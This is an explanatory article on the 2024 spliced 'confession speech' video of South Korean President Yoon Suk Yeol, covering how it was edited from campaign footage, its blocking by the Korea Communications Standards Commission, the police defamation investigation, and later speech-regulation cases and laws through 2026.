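# The fabricated confession speech video of South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol, February 2024

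## What the video showed and how it was made

A video of less than a minute, in which President Yoon Suk Yeol seemed to confess that his government was corrupt and incompetent, spread on South Korean social media in February 2024. Yoon was in his second year in office, and the general election for the National Assembly on 10 April was about seven weeks away. Election officials were already screening social media for AI-made fakes. Yoon, a former prosecutor general, had declared his candidacy for president at a press conference in June 2021 (The Asia Business Daily, 2021). He stood for the conservative People Power Party (PPP) and won in March 2022 by a "razor-thin margin" (Nam, 2022). He lost the office in April 2025, when the Constitutional Court upheld his impeachment.

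The clip of Yoon was a spliced video, made by cutting and reordering real footage with ordinary editing so that he seemed to say something else. Politicians and journalists at first suspected a deepfake, which is video, image or sound made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do what they did not. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) similarly defines deepfakes as wholly or partly fake content generated with AI. American fact-checkers call misleading edits that need no AI "cheap fakes". McCarthy (2022), in *‘Cheap fakes’*, applied the term to clips that cut President Joe Biden's remarks short or took them out of context. The editor of the Yoon clip did more than trim his remarks, and built new sentences out of old ones.

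### The clip and the speech behind it

The video runs 46 seconds in most press accounts, including The Nation Thailand's *Fake compilation video featuring President Yoon goes viral* (2024), a reprint from the Korea Herald. Lead Stories' *South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol Did NOT Make 'Confession Of Conscience'* (2024) examined a 53-second copy on TikTok and does not explain the difference. It also has the fullest English transcript. In the video, Yoon introduces himself by name as a man who enforced laws that harassed the people. He calls his own government "incompetent and corrupt" and accuses it of special privileges and foul play. He says he has ruined the country by clinging to an ideology that departs from common sense, and that his government has driven the self-employed and small business owners to despair. He says his dictionary contains "political revenge but no livelihood for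 the people", then thanks his listeners.

The footage came from Yoon's presidential campaign, though accounts differ slightly on the occasion. The Korea Times' *Yoon's office warns of strong response to fabricated video of president* (2024) describes it as a television debate, while most other reports, including The Asia Business Daily's *Police Detain 10 Individuals for Creating and Distributing 'President Yoon Seok-yeol Spliced Video'*, describe a televised speech from February 2022. Lead Stories, citing the Seoul police, dates the speech to 23 February 2022. The speech account is better supported because it comes from the investigators and fits a clip in which one man talks without interruption.

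Lead Stories links to the original speech without quoting it, but the clip's wording gives a fair idea of where the cuts fell. In February 2022 Yoon was the main opposition candidate, running against the record of a liberal administration, and "incompetent and corrupt" is the kind of thing a challenger calls the government in power. He could have spoken of a "Yoon Suk Yeol government" only as a future one. Replacing the rival's name with his would turn the attack into a confession. The line about the dictionary may have taken even less work. A candidate would be expected to promise livelihoods and no political revenge, and swapping the two reverses the promise. Every line in the transcript could have been made by cutting and joining.

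DeepBrain AI, a Seoul company, analysed the clip and concluded that someone had spliced it together from the candidate's speeches. The company was well placed to judge whether the clip used AI, because it had built a talking deepfake of Yoon from 20 hours of audio and video for his 2022 campaign. The campaign used the deepfake to answer voters' questions, and according to *AI for President*, viewers knew that they were watching a computer animation. A DeepBrain AI official explained the difference between deep-learning fakes and spliced edits in The Asia Business Daily's *Police Request KCSC to Block Fake Video of President Yoon*.

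The newspaper gives no details of that analysis, so on its own it is only a company's claim. The source footage is stronger evidence, because the police named the original speech and anyone can compare it with the spliced video, which uses the same picture and voice in a different order. The Korea Times' *Police book man in his 50s for creating fabricated video of Yoon* (2024) reported that the man who made the clip later admitted it to police. It is therefore almost certain how the video was made. Comparing the footage cannot establish why he made it, what its viewers believed, or whether anyone voted differently.

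### From November 2023 to February 2024

The video was about three months old when it became news. Lead Stories, citing Korean press reports on the investigation, says the first version was posted on TikTok on 23 November 2023. In *Police probe satirical edited video featuring President Yoon*, Korea Herald reporter Yoon Min-sik (2024) also dates the video to November and says it appeared on Instagram as well. He writes that it went viral in the week before Monday 26 February 2024.

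By then the PPP had already gone to the police. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Launch Forced Investigation into 'SNS President Deepfake Video'*, published that Monday, dates the party's complaint to "earlier this month". In the week the clip went viral, the police also asked the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC), which reviewed online content, to have it removed, and the commission agreed on Friday 23 February. The TikTok copy that Lead Stories examined dates from 22 February, the day the police request became public. Some of the spread may well have come from people who looked for the video because the authorities wanted it removed. The dates are consistent with that but do not prove it.

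TikTok, Instagram and Facebook recur in the press reports, and the police letter to the KCSC named the same three platforms, according to The Asia Business Daily. The number of people who saw the clip is unknown. Neither The Nation Thailand nor South China Morning Post's *South Korea’s Yoon accused of using ‘fake news’ crackdown to gag dissent* gives a view count, although both describe the clip as viral. Lead Stories found that the original post had become untraceable after the KCSC's decision, and any public view counter on it would have disappeared too.

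Copies of the video remained online after the original was gone. On 1 April, nine days before the vote, eight civil society organisations posted the video on their own platforms to protest the investigation. They announced the action in Open Net's *Eight Civil Society Organizations of Article 21 Net engage in online action* (2024).

### The word "virtual"

The maker marked the clip as fiction in its title, which the Korea Herald translates as "President Yoon's Fictionalized Sincere Confession Speech" and The Asia Business Daily as "Virtual Confession Speech of President Yoon". "Fictionalized" and "virtual" both translate the Korean phrase 가상으로 꾸며본, which Lead Stories renders as "made virtually". In English, "virtual" can misleadingly suggest computer graphics, but the Korean word 가상 also means imaginary or hypothetical, so a Korean reader would have understood something close to "an imagined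 confession".

The copy that Lead Stories examined was titled "President Yoon Suk Yeol's Confession of Conscience Speech", without the phrase that had labelled the speech as fictional. Lead Stories noted that other accounts reposted the clip with its full title, so labelled and unlabelled versions circulated together. South China Morning Post reported that people sharing the clip "often" dropped the full title. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, the president's spokesperson, Kim Soo-kyung, said at her briefing of 23 February that edited versions without the label were spreading widely, and that the video had to be eradicated even if the original was labelled. Neither newspaper gives a count. The Asia Business Daily also omitted the label on 26 February, when it gave the title as "President Yoon Seok-yeol's Confession Speech".

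The video's defenders and the KCSC disagreed about whether it could deceive anyone. Son Ji-won, a lawyer at the free-speech group Open Net, argued at a press conference that the clip was presented as fictional and offered opinions about Yoon, not statements of fact (Open Net, 2024). The groups that reposted it in April said a reasonable person would be unlikely to take it as factual. The KCSC judged the video likely to mislead the public into thinking that Yoon had made the remarks.

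Son's point about the label is a good one for the copies that still had it. For the others, the defence has to rest on the content, which makes it weaker, though far from hopeless. Sitting presidents do not normally tell the nation, weeks before an election, that they have ruined it and that their dictionary has room for political revenge. A real speech of that kind would also have led every news bulletin in the country. But the face and voice were Yoon's own, with none of the oddities that sometimes reveal a synthetic one, and a person scrolling past an untitled clip may not stop to think about the lack of news coverage. Lead Stories evidently thought it worth answering whether Yoon had made such a video, since its fact check opens with that question.

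The lawmakers and journalists who called the video a deepfake in February were wrong about the technique, but they had recognised that Yoon never gave the speech. Press accounts of the statements by Kim and the KCSC on 23 February mention no viewer who had believed the confession. The unlabelled copies could plausibly have fooled an inattentive viewer, but nobody showed how many people they did fool.

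A missing label is also weak evidence of motive. The maker put "virtual" in the title, which suggests that he expected viewers to understand the clip as invention. Those who left the word out may have meant to deceive, or may have been careless with a long title. At least one person who shared the clip kept the word, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What's Wrong with Satirical Videos of the President*. In the same article, the human rights lawyer Choi Seok-gun said that this person, whom police had questioned, had downloaded and posted the clip because it looked fun.

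### How a spliced video became a "deepfake"

The loss of the title also explains part of the confusion over how the video was made. According to the South China Morning Post, lawmakers and the news media speculated that the clip might be a deepfake because it no longer carried the words that identified it as fiction. They also had other reasons to suspect AI in an election season. Before the 2022 local elections, a fake video had shown Yoon endorsing a PPP candidate for governor of Namhae County, and in December 2023 the National Assembly had amended the election law to restrict deepfakes in campaigning.

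The Asia Business Daily reported DeepBrain AI's finding on 22 February, in the same article that mentioned the speculation, so the public could know what the clip was before the KCSC met on the 23rd. The Korea Times and the Korea Herald both described the video correctly in their reports of that meeting, and on the 26th Yoon Min-sik said explicitly that it was not the deepfake some local media had first reported.

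Some reports still called the clip a deepfake, including some in the newspaper that had printed the correction. On 23 February The Asia Business Daily's *War Against Deepfakes... US Biden and Trump Also* presented Yoon as a recent target of deepfakes and listed the clip alongside an AI-made robocall in Biden's voice. The article called the clip a "spliced video" when describing the KCSC's decision, but in the next sentence reported that the commission regarded it as the first domestic "deepfake content" of its kind. A day earlier the newspaper had reported that the commission considered it the first "fake video" of Yoon before the general election. Three days later the paper used "Deepfake Video" in a headline over a text that called the clip a montage of television speeches. The newspaper's story on Kim's briefing avoided the label but could still mislead readers, because it described "a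 figure resembling President Yoon" when the man on the screen was Yoon.

According to the South China Morning Post, the National Union of Media Workers accused the authorities of calling the video "deepfake disinformation" so that they could block it, because the law gave them no grounds to punish plain satire. Kim's reported words do not support this. She called the clip false and manipulated, which it was, and did not attribute it to AI. But on the day she spoke, the Korea Communications Commission, a separate regulator, met Google, Meta and other platform companies to discuss deepfakes, and the police were considering whether the clip broke the election law. Newspaper readers could easily have conflated her statement with these other events.

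Later sources used more accurate terms. In November 2024 the headline of The Asia Business Daily's *Police Send Producer of 'Fake Video Splicing President Yoon' to Prosecutors* correctly described the technique as splicing, and Freedom House's internet freedom survey, *South Korea*, describes a "compilation video". Sources that agreed the video was edited still differed on what to call it. Within three days the Korea Herald had moved from "fake compilation video" to "satirical edited video". The president's office had already objected to the satire label at the briefing of 23 February, when Kim expressed serious concern that some outlets were treating the clip as satire, or as acceptable because its title marked it as fiction.

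## How the regulator blocked the video

On 23 February 2024, the day of Kim's briefing, the Korea Communications Standards Commission (KCSC) voted to have the confession video removed from social media. The Seoul police had asked for this two days earlier. The commission acted without a court ruling, which it did not need.

### The commission and its requests

The KCSC, established in 2008, reviewed broadcasts and online content. It was independent by statute, but the president and the National Assembly appointed its nine members. By convention, the government and its party chose more than half of them, six of the nine according to Freedom House. A coalition of 16 civil society and media groups warned in Article 21 Net's *Revealing the reality of violations of freedom of expression* (2024) that a government majority with such broad powers could easily censor dissent.

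A case could begin with a complaint or with a request from the police or another agency. The commission's communications review subcommittee checked the post against the law and the commission's own review rules, which also covered harmful but legal content. If the subcommittee found a breach, the commission asked the company carrying the content to delete the post or cut off access. The commission reported blocking 220,403 websites and pages in 2023, or about 600 a day. Ordinary cases took weeks. Seo (2026) reports in *Government to Delete Posts Encouraging 'AI Cheating'* that 3,221 items decided at one regular meeting in September 2022 had waited 27 days on average. The commission could call an emergency meeting for urgent cases.

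According to Freedom House, providers that failed to comply with a request from the commission risked up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $15,000) under the Network Act, the law on information and communications networks. The courts could cancel a request, as they can other official acts. In March 2016 the commission asked eight Korean companies and a government data centre to block North Korea Tech, a foreign website. Martyn Williams, a British citizen living in the United States, sued, and in *Claim for Cancellation of a Correction Request* (2017) the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled the part of the request that concerned the site.

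Internet providers can block a whole foreign website in this way, but they cannot easily block a single video on TikTok or Instagram, so the commission needed the platforms' help. In The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC Initiates Rapid Review Process for Deepfake Videos of President Yoon*, published in February 2025, a Google Korea representative explained how YouTube handles such complaints. If someone reports a video under a local law and YouTube judges that it may break that law, the company takes it down even if its own policies would allow it. Viewers then see a notice that the video is unavailable in their country. YouTube therefore makes its own judgment about each complaint, and a blocked video may still be available in other countries.

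### From the police letter to the vote

The Asia Business Daily dates the police's written request to Wednesday 21 February, while The Korea Times dates it to Thursday the 22nd. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because when the letter was reported on the 22nd, The Asia Business Daily wrote that the police had "recently" sent it, and the commission had already scheduled an emergency meeting for the next day. The newspaper expected the commission to delete and block the video immediately, so the outcome seemed settled a day before the vote.

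In the letter, the police cited the KCSC's review rules, the Network Act, and the act that set up the communications regulators. They identified the posts by their full title, so they were asking the commission to remove posts that still carried the word marking the speech as fiction. The president's office, however, later defended the removal by pointing to copies that had lost that word.

The subcommittee met on Friday, 23 February, and voted unanimously. Neither The Korea Times nor The Nation Thailand reports how many posts the decision covered or which members voted. The commission planned to then send formal requests to Instagram, Facebook and TikTok. Open Net's account of a protest against the police investigation dates the meeting to 23 March, which must be an error because the protest took place on 27 February.

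At her briefing that day, Kim criticised the press as well as the video. She said outlets that described it as satire were acting against the calling of the press, "which should root out fake news". She also asked the whole of society to help stop such videos spreading before the April election, and promised a strong response to any more of them. The president's office had good reason to deny that Yoon had spoken the words, but telling journalists not to call the clip satire was harder to justify, since the two sides disputed whether it was.

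It is uncertain how far the platforms complied. The original post disappeared, but the uploader could have deleted it. Lead Stories captured a copy still on TikTok on 27 February, four days after the vote. Freedom House checked Meta's public record of content restrictions in South Korea and concluded that it was unclear whether the video had been taken down.

### The social order rule

The commission relied on Article 8 of its review rules, which bars information "likely to significantly harm good morals and other social order" (Open Net's translation). According to press reports, it applied the article because the video could cause significant social confusion and could mislead people into thinking that Yoon had made the remarks. Presumably the commission expected the confusion to result from people being misled. The reports do not say what form the confusion would take, or why a denial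 from the president's office would not have cleared it up.

The commission had used this reasoning before Yoon took office. In 2021, under a liberal president, it blocked eight YouTube videos claiming that a collision with a submarine had sunk the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship lost in 2010. Cha reports in *'Cheonanham Incident Distortion' YouTube Access Blocked* that the subcommittee cited social confusion and overturned its own decision from October of that year. The standard is imprecise, since it let the same body reach opposite results on the same videos within three months.

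The decision does not seem to have depended on how the clip was made. The day before the vote, The Asia Business Daily reported that the commission saw it as the first fake video of Yoon before the general election and as "information causing social confusion". A video made without AI could fit both descriptions. If the commission mistook the clip for a deepfake, that probably made no legal difference, because Article 8, as Open Net quotes it, is about the effect of information on society, and a spliced video can mislead viewers just as a synthetic one can. The use of AI did matter under the new election rules on deepfakes, but The Asia Business Daily also reported that the National Election Commission (NEC), which runs South Korean elections, did not think the clip violated the election law.

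This weakens the media workers' union's claim that the authorities needed the deepfake label to block the clip, because they had a rule broad enough to block it without the label. The label could still have made an emergency meeting look more reasonable to the public, since officials had been warning for months about deepfakes as an election threat.

### The censorship argument and the reply

Critics of the decision made their fullest case on 14 March 2024, when Article 21 Net presented its papers to the press. In its paper, Open Net called the clip obvious satire and argued that criticism of a president deserves more protection than other speech. It objected to review standards that went beyond illegal content to cover "harmful" information and "social chaos", and considered it even worse that the police had made the request. It also argued that the only possible purpose of an emergency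 meeting about a video posted the previous November was to spare the president's feelings or remove criticism before the election.

The last of these arguments is overstated. The clip had been online since November but went viral only in the week of the meeting, which is an ordinary reason to act quickly. The objection to the standard is much harder to answer. Someone who edits a politician's speech into a joke can find out roughly what defamation is, but cannot know in advance whether a majority of commissioners will find the result harmful to social order.

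The government replied that the video used the president's own face and voice for a false confession, that unlabelled copies were spreading widely, and that an election was less than two months away. According to the South China Morning Post, ruling conservatives also said that officials were only restoring balance to a media scene full of "distorted and biased" reports by left-leaning journalists. That complaint does little to justify removing a 46-second clip by an anonymous member of the public. The argument about unlabelled copies is better, because their viewers had only the content to judge by. But it supports only a request to remove those copies, and the police had asked for the removal of posts that carried the label. Separating the two would have meant more work for the platforms, but they could have identified the labelled posts by the title.

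The lack of a court order mattered mainly because challenging a block in court is slow. Williams won his case about 13 months after the commission asked providers to block his site. According to Freedom House, the Administrative Court in May 2024 upheld a 2021 order against the website of Women on Web, a Canadian organisation that provides information on contraception and abortion, and the site stayed blocked. A political satirist who sued in February 2024 was unlikely to get a judgment before 10 April. No court is known to have reviewed the decision of 23 February or ruled on whether the social order ground can justify blocking satire of a president, so it remains unclear whether the commission acted constitutionally.

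Critics also doubted that the commission was independent of the president. Its chair, Ryu Hee-rim, took office in September 2023. A whistleblower then reported that he had enlisted relatives and acquaintances to file at least 50 petitions against Newstapa, a news site that had reported on a corruption scandal involving Yoon. The petitions helped bring about an urgent review and fines for broadcasters that had covered Newstapa's report. Ryu responded by calling the whistleblower a criminal who had leaked personal information, according to *The KCSC's head keeps the discussion on his alleged contracted civil petitioning* (Kang, 2024).

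In January 2024 the commission backed the dismissal of two of its three opposition members, while the ruling side held four seats, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCSC Approves Proposal to Dismiss Two Opposition Members Amid 'Profanity Controversy'*. Open Net complained in *Joint Action to Stop Media Hijacking* (2024) that the commission had not operated with all nine members since August 2023. A unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence that both political camps wanted the video removed. In the same month the commission had also ordered internet providers to block 37 videos about Yoon's late arrivals at work, citing national security.

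None of this proves that Ryu or the president's office dictated the decision on the confession video. The only documented request came from the police. The commission's critics still had good reason to distrust it, and its built-in government majority would have been a problem under any chair. Open Net's *Internet Censorship by the KCSC, Is It Okay as It Is?* (2024) traces government dominance of the commission to its founding.

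### Two more videos in February 2025

A year later the commission used the same ground again. By then the National Assembly had impeached Yoon, and he was awaiting the Constitutional Court's ruling. On 15 February 2025 protesters at a rally in Gwangju showed a video with the faces of Yoon and his wife, Kim Keon-hee, superimposed on other figures. The president's office called it "a blatant insult to the head of state" and filed a complaint against two YouTubers under a law on sexual crimes, as reported in The Korea Times' *Presidential office files complaint against YouTubers over deepfake video of Yoon* (2025).

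The KCSC opened a rapid review, and on 18 February it blocked two videos for causing social disorder. Article 21 Net's *[Joint Statement] Condemns the KCSC for which censors satire contents* (2025) describes both. One was an animation of the couple in jail, with their faces composited in. The other edited real footage to make Yoon declare himself a "monster destroying liberal democracy", added fake scenes of him drinking beer and smoking, and carried a notice that it was AI-generated and not real.

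The second video closely resembles the confession video, since both used Yoon's image against him in a mock declaration. The decision on the second video is harder to defend than the one in 2024. The video carried a disclaimer and no general election was weeks away, so much of the government's earlier argument no longer applies. The coalition called the social disorder clause overly broad and probably unconstitutional.

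### The successor and the 2026 law

The Broadcasting Media Communications Deliberation Committee has since replaced the KCSC. It held its first regular meeting on 12 March 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Broadcasting Media Deliberation Committee Eases Sanction on MBC's "2 O'Clock News Focus"*. Some English-language reports still use the old name. *KCSC Blocks 4 Social Media Accounts for Defaming 'Comfort Women'* (Bae, 2026) describes a subcommittee that still decides on blocking and account closures.

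The successor can also still act against speech that breaks no law. On 22 September 2026, its five-member subcommittee voted unanimously to block 11 Instagram and YouTube accounts, along with several hundred posts, that mocked the death of former president Roh Moo-hyun or insulted his family. Kim (2026), in *First Access Block for Social Media 'Mocking Former President Roh Moo-hyun'*, reports that the committee classed the material as harmful, not illegal. Abuse of a dead man and his relatives is quite different from criticism of a president in office, but the decision shows that the successor still has the power critics attacked under Yoon, a conservative, and has now used it to protect the memory of a liberal.

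A revised Network Act, in force since 7 July 2026, adds a second route for acting against "false or manipulated" information. The term includes content that is wholly or partly untrue, and content altered so that audiences believe it to be factual, according to Jung (2026), in *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force*. Large platforms must take complaints about such content and may remove it if it breaks their own policies. They must then tell the poster why, and the poster has six months to object. Officials said that courts, not a government agency, have the final word on what counts as false or manipulated, according to Ahn (2026), in *Eight Companies Including Naver, Kakao, Google and DC Inside Covered by False-Information Rules*.

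The law's heaviest civil penalty applies to publishers with a large audience. Jung's *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules* (2026) explains that courts can award up to five times the proven loss against people who post regularly, have more than 100,000 subscribers or average monthly views, and deliberately spread harmful falsehoods for unfair advantage, which can be money or political influence. PPP leaders wore black masks to protest against the law, two years after their party reported the confession video to the police.

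How the law treats parody is less clear than the government's assurances suggest. Officials told Jung that it is not meant to restrict political criticism or satire, but they were answering a question about its separate rules on hate speech. The treatment of a clip like the confession video would depend largely on whether the alteration misled people, which the two sides disputed in 2024, and also on the poster's purpose. The Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body that reviews disputed posts for its member platforms, says that falsity alone is not enough and also looks for the intent the law requires and specific harm to someone's rights or the public interest. Byun (2026) reported in *KISO's First 23 Reviews of False or Manipulated Content All 'Not Applicable'* that none of its first 23 cases met this test. Under KISO's approach, a labelled joke about a president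 should be fairly safe.

By October KISO had found three items that did qualify, including an AI-made fake newspaper that distorted the history of the 1980 Gwangju uprising, and had asked its members to delete or block them. YouTube decides such cases under its own policies, and Byun's *First KISO Measures on False or Manipulated Information* (2026) notes complaints that this puts Korean platforms at a disadvantage. Foreign companies do have duties under the new law, and The Korea Times' *Korea says revised network act nondiscriminatory, vows continued talks with US* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry denied the law discriminates against them.

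## The police investigation and the defamation case

In February 2024 the PPP filed a complaint accusing the uploader of "defamation by means of false information" under the Network Act, according to Yoon Min-sik. The complaint started a criminal investigation that continued long after the KCSC's vote and the April election. In November the police referred five people to prosecutors. The referral meant that the police thought the evidence supported a charge, but it was not an indictment. No later step in the case is known.

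### From the complaint to the referral

Seoul police chief Cho Ji-ho announced the investigation at a press briefing on 26 February. His officers had the ID of the account that had apparently posted the original video, and had carried out a search and seizure to identify who was behind it. The Asia Business Daily reported that they were looking for violations of the Network Act and the Public Official Election Act. Critics worried that the police would stretch the election law to fit the clip. Cho replied that they would not punish the uploader arbitrarily and were acting within the limits of a court-issued warrant. This only partly addressed the concern, because a judge who signs a warrant decides only that there are grounds for suspicion, not that the clip was a crime.

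The police took several more weeks to identify the maker. On 20 March they had the names of several people who had posted the clip and were still checking whether one of them had created it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Some Posters of 'President Spliced Video' Identified*. On 8 April, two days before the election, Cho announced that they had formally registered the maker, a man in his fifties who lived outside Seoul, as a suspect. Cho said he was "working for a political party" but would not say which one, The Korea Times reported. None of the press accounts suggests that the party ordered the video or knew about it. Mentioning a party at all so close to the vote was hardly neutral, though naming it would have been a more serious intervention.

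The police had also booked nine people for distributing the clip. By 8 April they had questioned three and planned to question the other six, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Detain 10 Individuals*, which describes bookings and no detentions despite its headline. Freedom House writes that police arrested the maker in March, but it probably has both the date and the procedure wrong, since the reports of Cho's briefing agree on a booking announced in April. Freedom House also cites a report by the broadcaster MBC that police raided people who had only shared the clip and imposed travel bans on them. The police wanted to know whether the sharing was coordinated. That would justify questioning people who had posted the same video, but a travel ban is severe for someone suspected only of reposting a 46-second clip.

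One of the people questioned became the campaigners' main example. At a press conference outside police headquarters on 2 May, Open Net's lawyer Son Ji-won, who had sat in on the interrogation, said that this person feared being treated like a political prisoner, had put their shop up for sale and had changed their social media account. Son believed that the ruling party had filed the complaint to warn the public that even minor criticism of the president could bring punishment. Choi Seok-gun, the human rights lawyer, compared the case to the "Makgeolli Security Law" of the 1970s, nicknamed for the punishment of people who insulted President Park Chung-hee while drinking rice wine. The Asia Business Daily reported both lawyers' remarks. Choi's comparison goes too far, because nobody is known to have been convicted over the confession video. Son's account comes from one side and concerns one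 person. It cannot show what the PPP intended, but it does show that an investigation can harm a suspect long before any court hears the case.

The police referred the maker to prosecutors on 1 November 2024 and announced it a week later. The Asia Business Daily, which calls him Mr. A, reports that the police had been investigating "Mr. A and 11 others", referred five people including him, and cleared "the remaining five". Those outcomes cover ten people, matching the one maker and nine distributors of April and May, but "Mr. A and 11 others" would be twelve. The mismatch may come from translation, since a common Korean phrase for "11 people including Mr. A" is easy to misread as "Mr. A and 11 others", but that would still leave one person unaccounted for. The outcomes for ten people are the most reliable figures, and it is unclear whether the police investigated anyone else.

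The newspaper does not say why the police cleared five people but referred the maker and the other four distributors to prosecutors. It is also not known whether prosecutors indicted any of those referred, dropped the case or are still considering it.

### Was the clip defamatory?

The three main elements of the offence under the Network Act are a false statement of fact made publicly online, an intent to disparage someone, and resulting harm to that person's reputation. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $39,000), according to Freedom House. Ordinary defamation carries at most five years or 10 million won. The Network Act is harsher on the theory that online statements spread faster and further.

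Little of what Yoon seems to say in the clip is a statement of fact. "Incompetent" and the claim that he ruined the country are judgements, and the line about his dictionary is a figure of speech. "Corrupt" is closer to a factual accusation, but the clip mentions no bribe or beneficiary. According to Financial News' *Police decide not to refer columnist who criticized President Lee to prosecutors* (2026), a Seoul police station used similar reasoning in December 2025 when it declined to refer a columnist who had criticised President Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's liberal successor. It found that the column expressed personal opinion and could hardly be read as alleging false facts.

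Prosecutors would do better to argue that the false fact is the confession itself, since whether Yoon gave such a speech is a question of fact, and he did not. A title that describes the confession as imagined does not present it as real, though a title that has lost the word "virtual" arguably does. The maker may therefore have a better defence than someone who reposted his video under a shortened title. His best evidence is the title the police cited when they accused him of uploading the video, "A Virtual Confession Speech by President Yoon".

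Whether the maker had a purpose to disparage is harder to judge from outside. The maker obviously wanted to make Yoon look bad, but all political satirists want that for their targets, and courts weigh that aim against the public interest in what was said. In September 2026 the Incheon District Court acquitted a YouTuber who had alleged that Lee raised a slush fund when he was mayor of Seongnam. According to Seoul Shinmun, the court found that a purpose to disparage was hard to establish because Lee had been a public figure and a leading presidential candidate at the time and the remarks concerned the public interest. Criticism of a sitting president's record before a general election should qualify as a matter of public interest at least as easily.

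The maker of the clip could be in a weaker position than a YouTuber who repeats an allegation. The YouTuber can say that he believed it, but the maker knew that Yoon had never said the sentences in that order. That knowledge would be strong evidence of bad faith if a court took the clip as a serious claim that Yoon had confessed, but not if it took the clip as a joke, because satirists always know that they are making things up. The maker's work for a party might suggest a partisan motive, but partisans can also speak in the public interest. The evidence of bad faith is weakest for people who reposted the clip because it looked fun, as Choi said one of the suspects had.

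The element of harm also depends on whether viewers took the confession as real. Prosecutors need to show only that a statement could lower a person's standing, not that it did. A real admission of corruption would lower a president's standing, but viewers who recognise the clip as parody learn only that its maker thinks badly of Yoon. Much of the speech is also about his government rather than him.

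According to Open Net, Son said at the 27 February protest that the label and the lack of factual claims left "no room for the crime of defamation". That conclusion is too broad for the copies without the label. An activist at the protest also cited a 2011 comment by the UN Human Rights Committee that even heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism. This principle supports reading the offence narrowly when the subject is a president, but it does not settle whether a false quotation counts as criticism. The public evidence makes a weak case against the video's maker and a somewhat stronger one against anyone who knowingly removed the label. There is no report that the police distinguished between the two.

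### Yoon's power to end the case

Under the Network Act, the state cannot prosecute defamation if the victim says he does not want the suspect punished. Anyone can file the complaint, so the PPP could file one for Yoon. But Yoon could have stopped the case at any time before the referral with a short written statement. The campaigners at the May press conference asked him for one and asked the PPP to withdraw its complaint.

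Yoon had used this procedure in 2021, after Cho Kuk, a former justice minister, posted edited footage of Yoon's 2019 confirmation hearing with a caption that made Yoon appear to support taking investigative powers away from prosecutors. A civic group filed a complaint under the same provision. Yoon told the police that Cho's claim was untrue but that he did not want Cho punished, and they closed the case, according to Choi in *Yoon Seok-yeol Submits Statement of No Punishment Request for Himself*. Yoon presumably made no such statement about the confession video, since it would have obliged the police to close the case instead of referring it.

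The rule still applies. The writer Rhyu Si-min had said that Lee "deceived the people" over his plans to reform the prosecution service. In October 2026 the police closed a case against him over the remark after the presidential office told them in writing that Lee did not want him punished, Seoul Shinmun reported. The rule spares some critics, but it also means that whether they are prosecuted can depend on the president's goodwill.

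Because the PPP alleged defamation, it could file the complaint for Yoon, and he could stay silent rather than accuse his critics personally. South Korea has a separate offence of insult, which covers contempt and abuse, does not require a false statement of fact, and carries a maximum prison term of only one year. That offence would seem to suit a mocking video better, but Freedom House explains that it requires a complaint from the victim himself.

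### The deepfake provision of the election law

The police also considered Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act, which restricts deepfakes in election campaigning. The National Assembly passed it on 20 December 2023 and it took effect on 29 January 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th*. It bans producing, editing, distributing, screening or posting "virtual sounds, images or videos" that are hard to tell from reality for election campaigning, from 90 days before an election until election day. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of between 10 million and 50 million won. Outside that period, such material is legal if labeled, and omitting the label carries a fine of up to 10 million won.

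The 90-day period before the April 2024 election began on 11 January, but the ban applied only from 29 January, when the law came into force. The maker had posted his clip the previous November, before the Assembly passed the law, so he could not have broken the ban unless he posted the clip again later. People who shared it in February did so while the ban was in force, so if the article covered the clip at all, it would have applied to them but probably not to the maker.

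It is less clear whether the article covers footage edited without AI. Verfassungsblog's *Every Fake You Make* (2024) translates the text as covering material made with "artificial intelligence technology or other means". Open Net (2025) quotes the same paragraph without "or other means". Under the longer version, a prosecutor could argue that splicing is one of the "other means" and that a speech Yoon never gave is "virtual" even if every frame of it is real. But the article's title refers to deepfake videos, and Nam In-soon, who chaired the committee behind the bill, said the bill's purpose was to regulate the indiscriminate use of AI in election periods. It would be a stretch to apply a provision with that history, and a possible seven-year sentence, to ordinary video editing.

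The strongest objection to using the article is that it covers only election campaigning. Yoon was not a candidate in the April 2024 election, and the clip's transcript mentions no candidate and does not tell anyone how to vote. An attack on a president can hurt his party, but if that made it campaigning, so would nearly all criticism of a government before an election. On 22 February the NEC said that the clip was hard to regard as a fake or deepfake video related to the general election campaign and did not violate the election law, The Asia Business Daily reported. The NEC's opinion does not bind the police or the courts, but the NEC enforces the campaign rules, and the police had little reason to treat the question as unsettled four days later.

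According to Open Net's account of the protest on 27 February, the police had already applied Article 82-8. Son suggested that they were forcing it onto the clip to win public support because the defamation case was weak, but this is a guess about their motive. Press reports from 26 February say only that the police were examining whether the clip broke the election law. Reports from 20 March, and later ones on the April bookings and the November referral, mention only defamation, so the police evidently gave up on the election law.

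If someone had made the same confession with AI and shared it as campaign material in February, the label would not have protected them. When Open Net asked the Constitutional Court to strike the article down in October 2025, it stressed that the ban applies whether or not a deepfake is true, labelled or made with the subject's consent. Verfassungsblog also notes that prosecutors do not have to prove actual or probable harm. Lawmakers may have wanted a rule that is easy to enforce in the last weeks of a campaign, when there is little time to argue about what viewers believed. However, the rule means an obvious parody could bring a heavier sentence than ordinary defamation.

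### Similar cases under President Lee

Complaints about political speech continued after Yoon lost office. On 13 January 2026 a woman in her thirties posted footage of Lee and the Japanese prime minister playing the drums together, with a news caption saying that Yoon had smiled as prosecutors demanded the death penalty for him. Both events had made headlines that day. The caption was genuine and came from the news channel YTN, according to Open Net's *Copyright Law Should Not Be Used to Criminalize Political Satire* (2026), although the police treated it as a false subtitle. Like the confession video, the post combined real material into something that was never broadcast. The woman told police she wanted to show the contrasting fates of the two presidents and had made the edit "just for fun".

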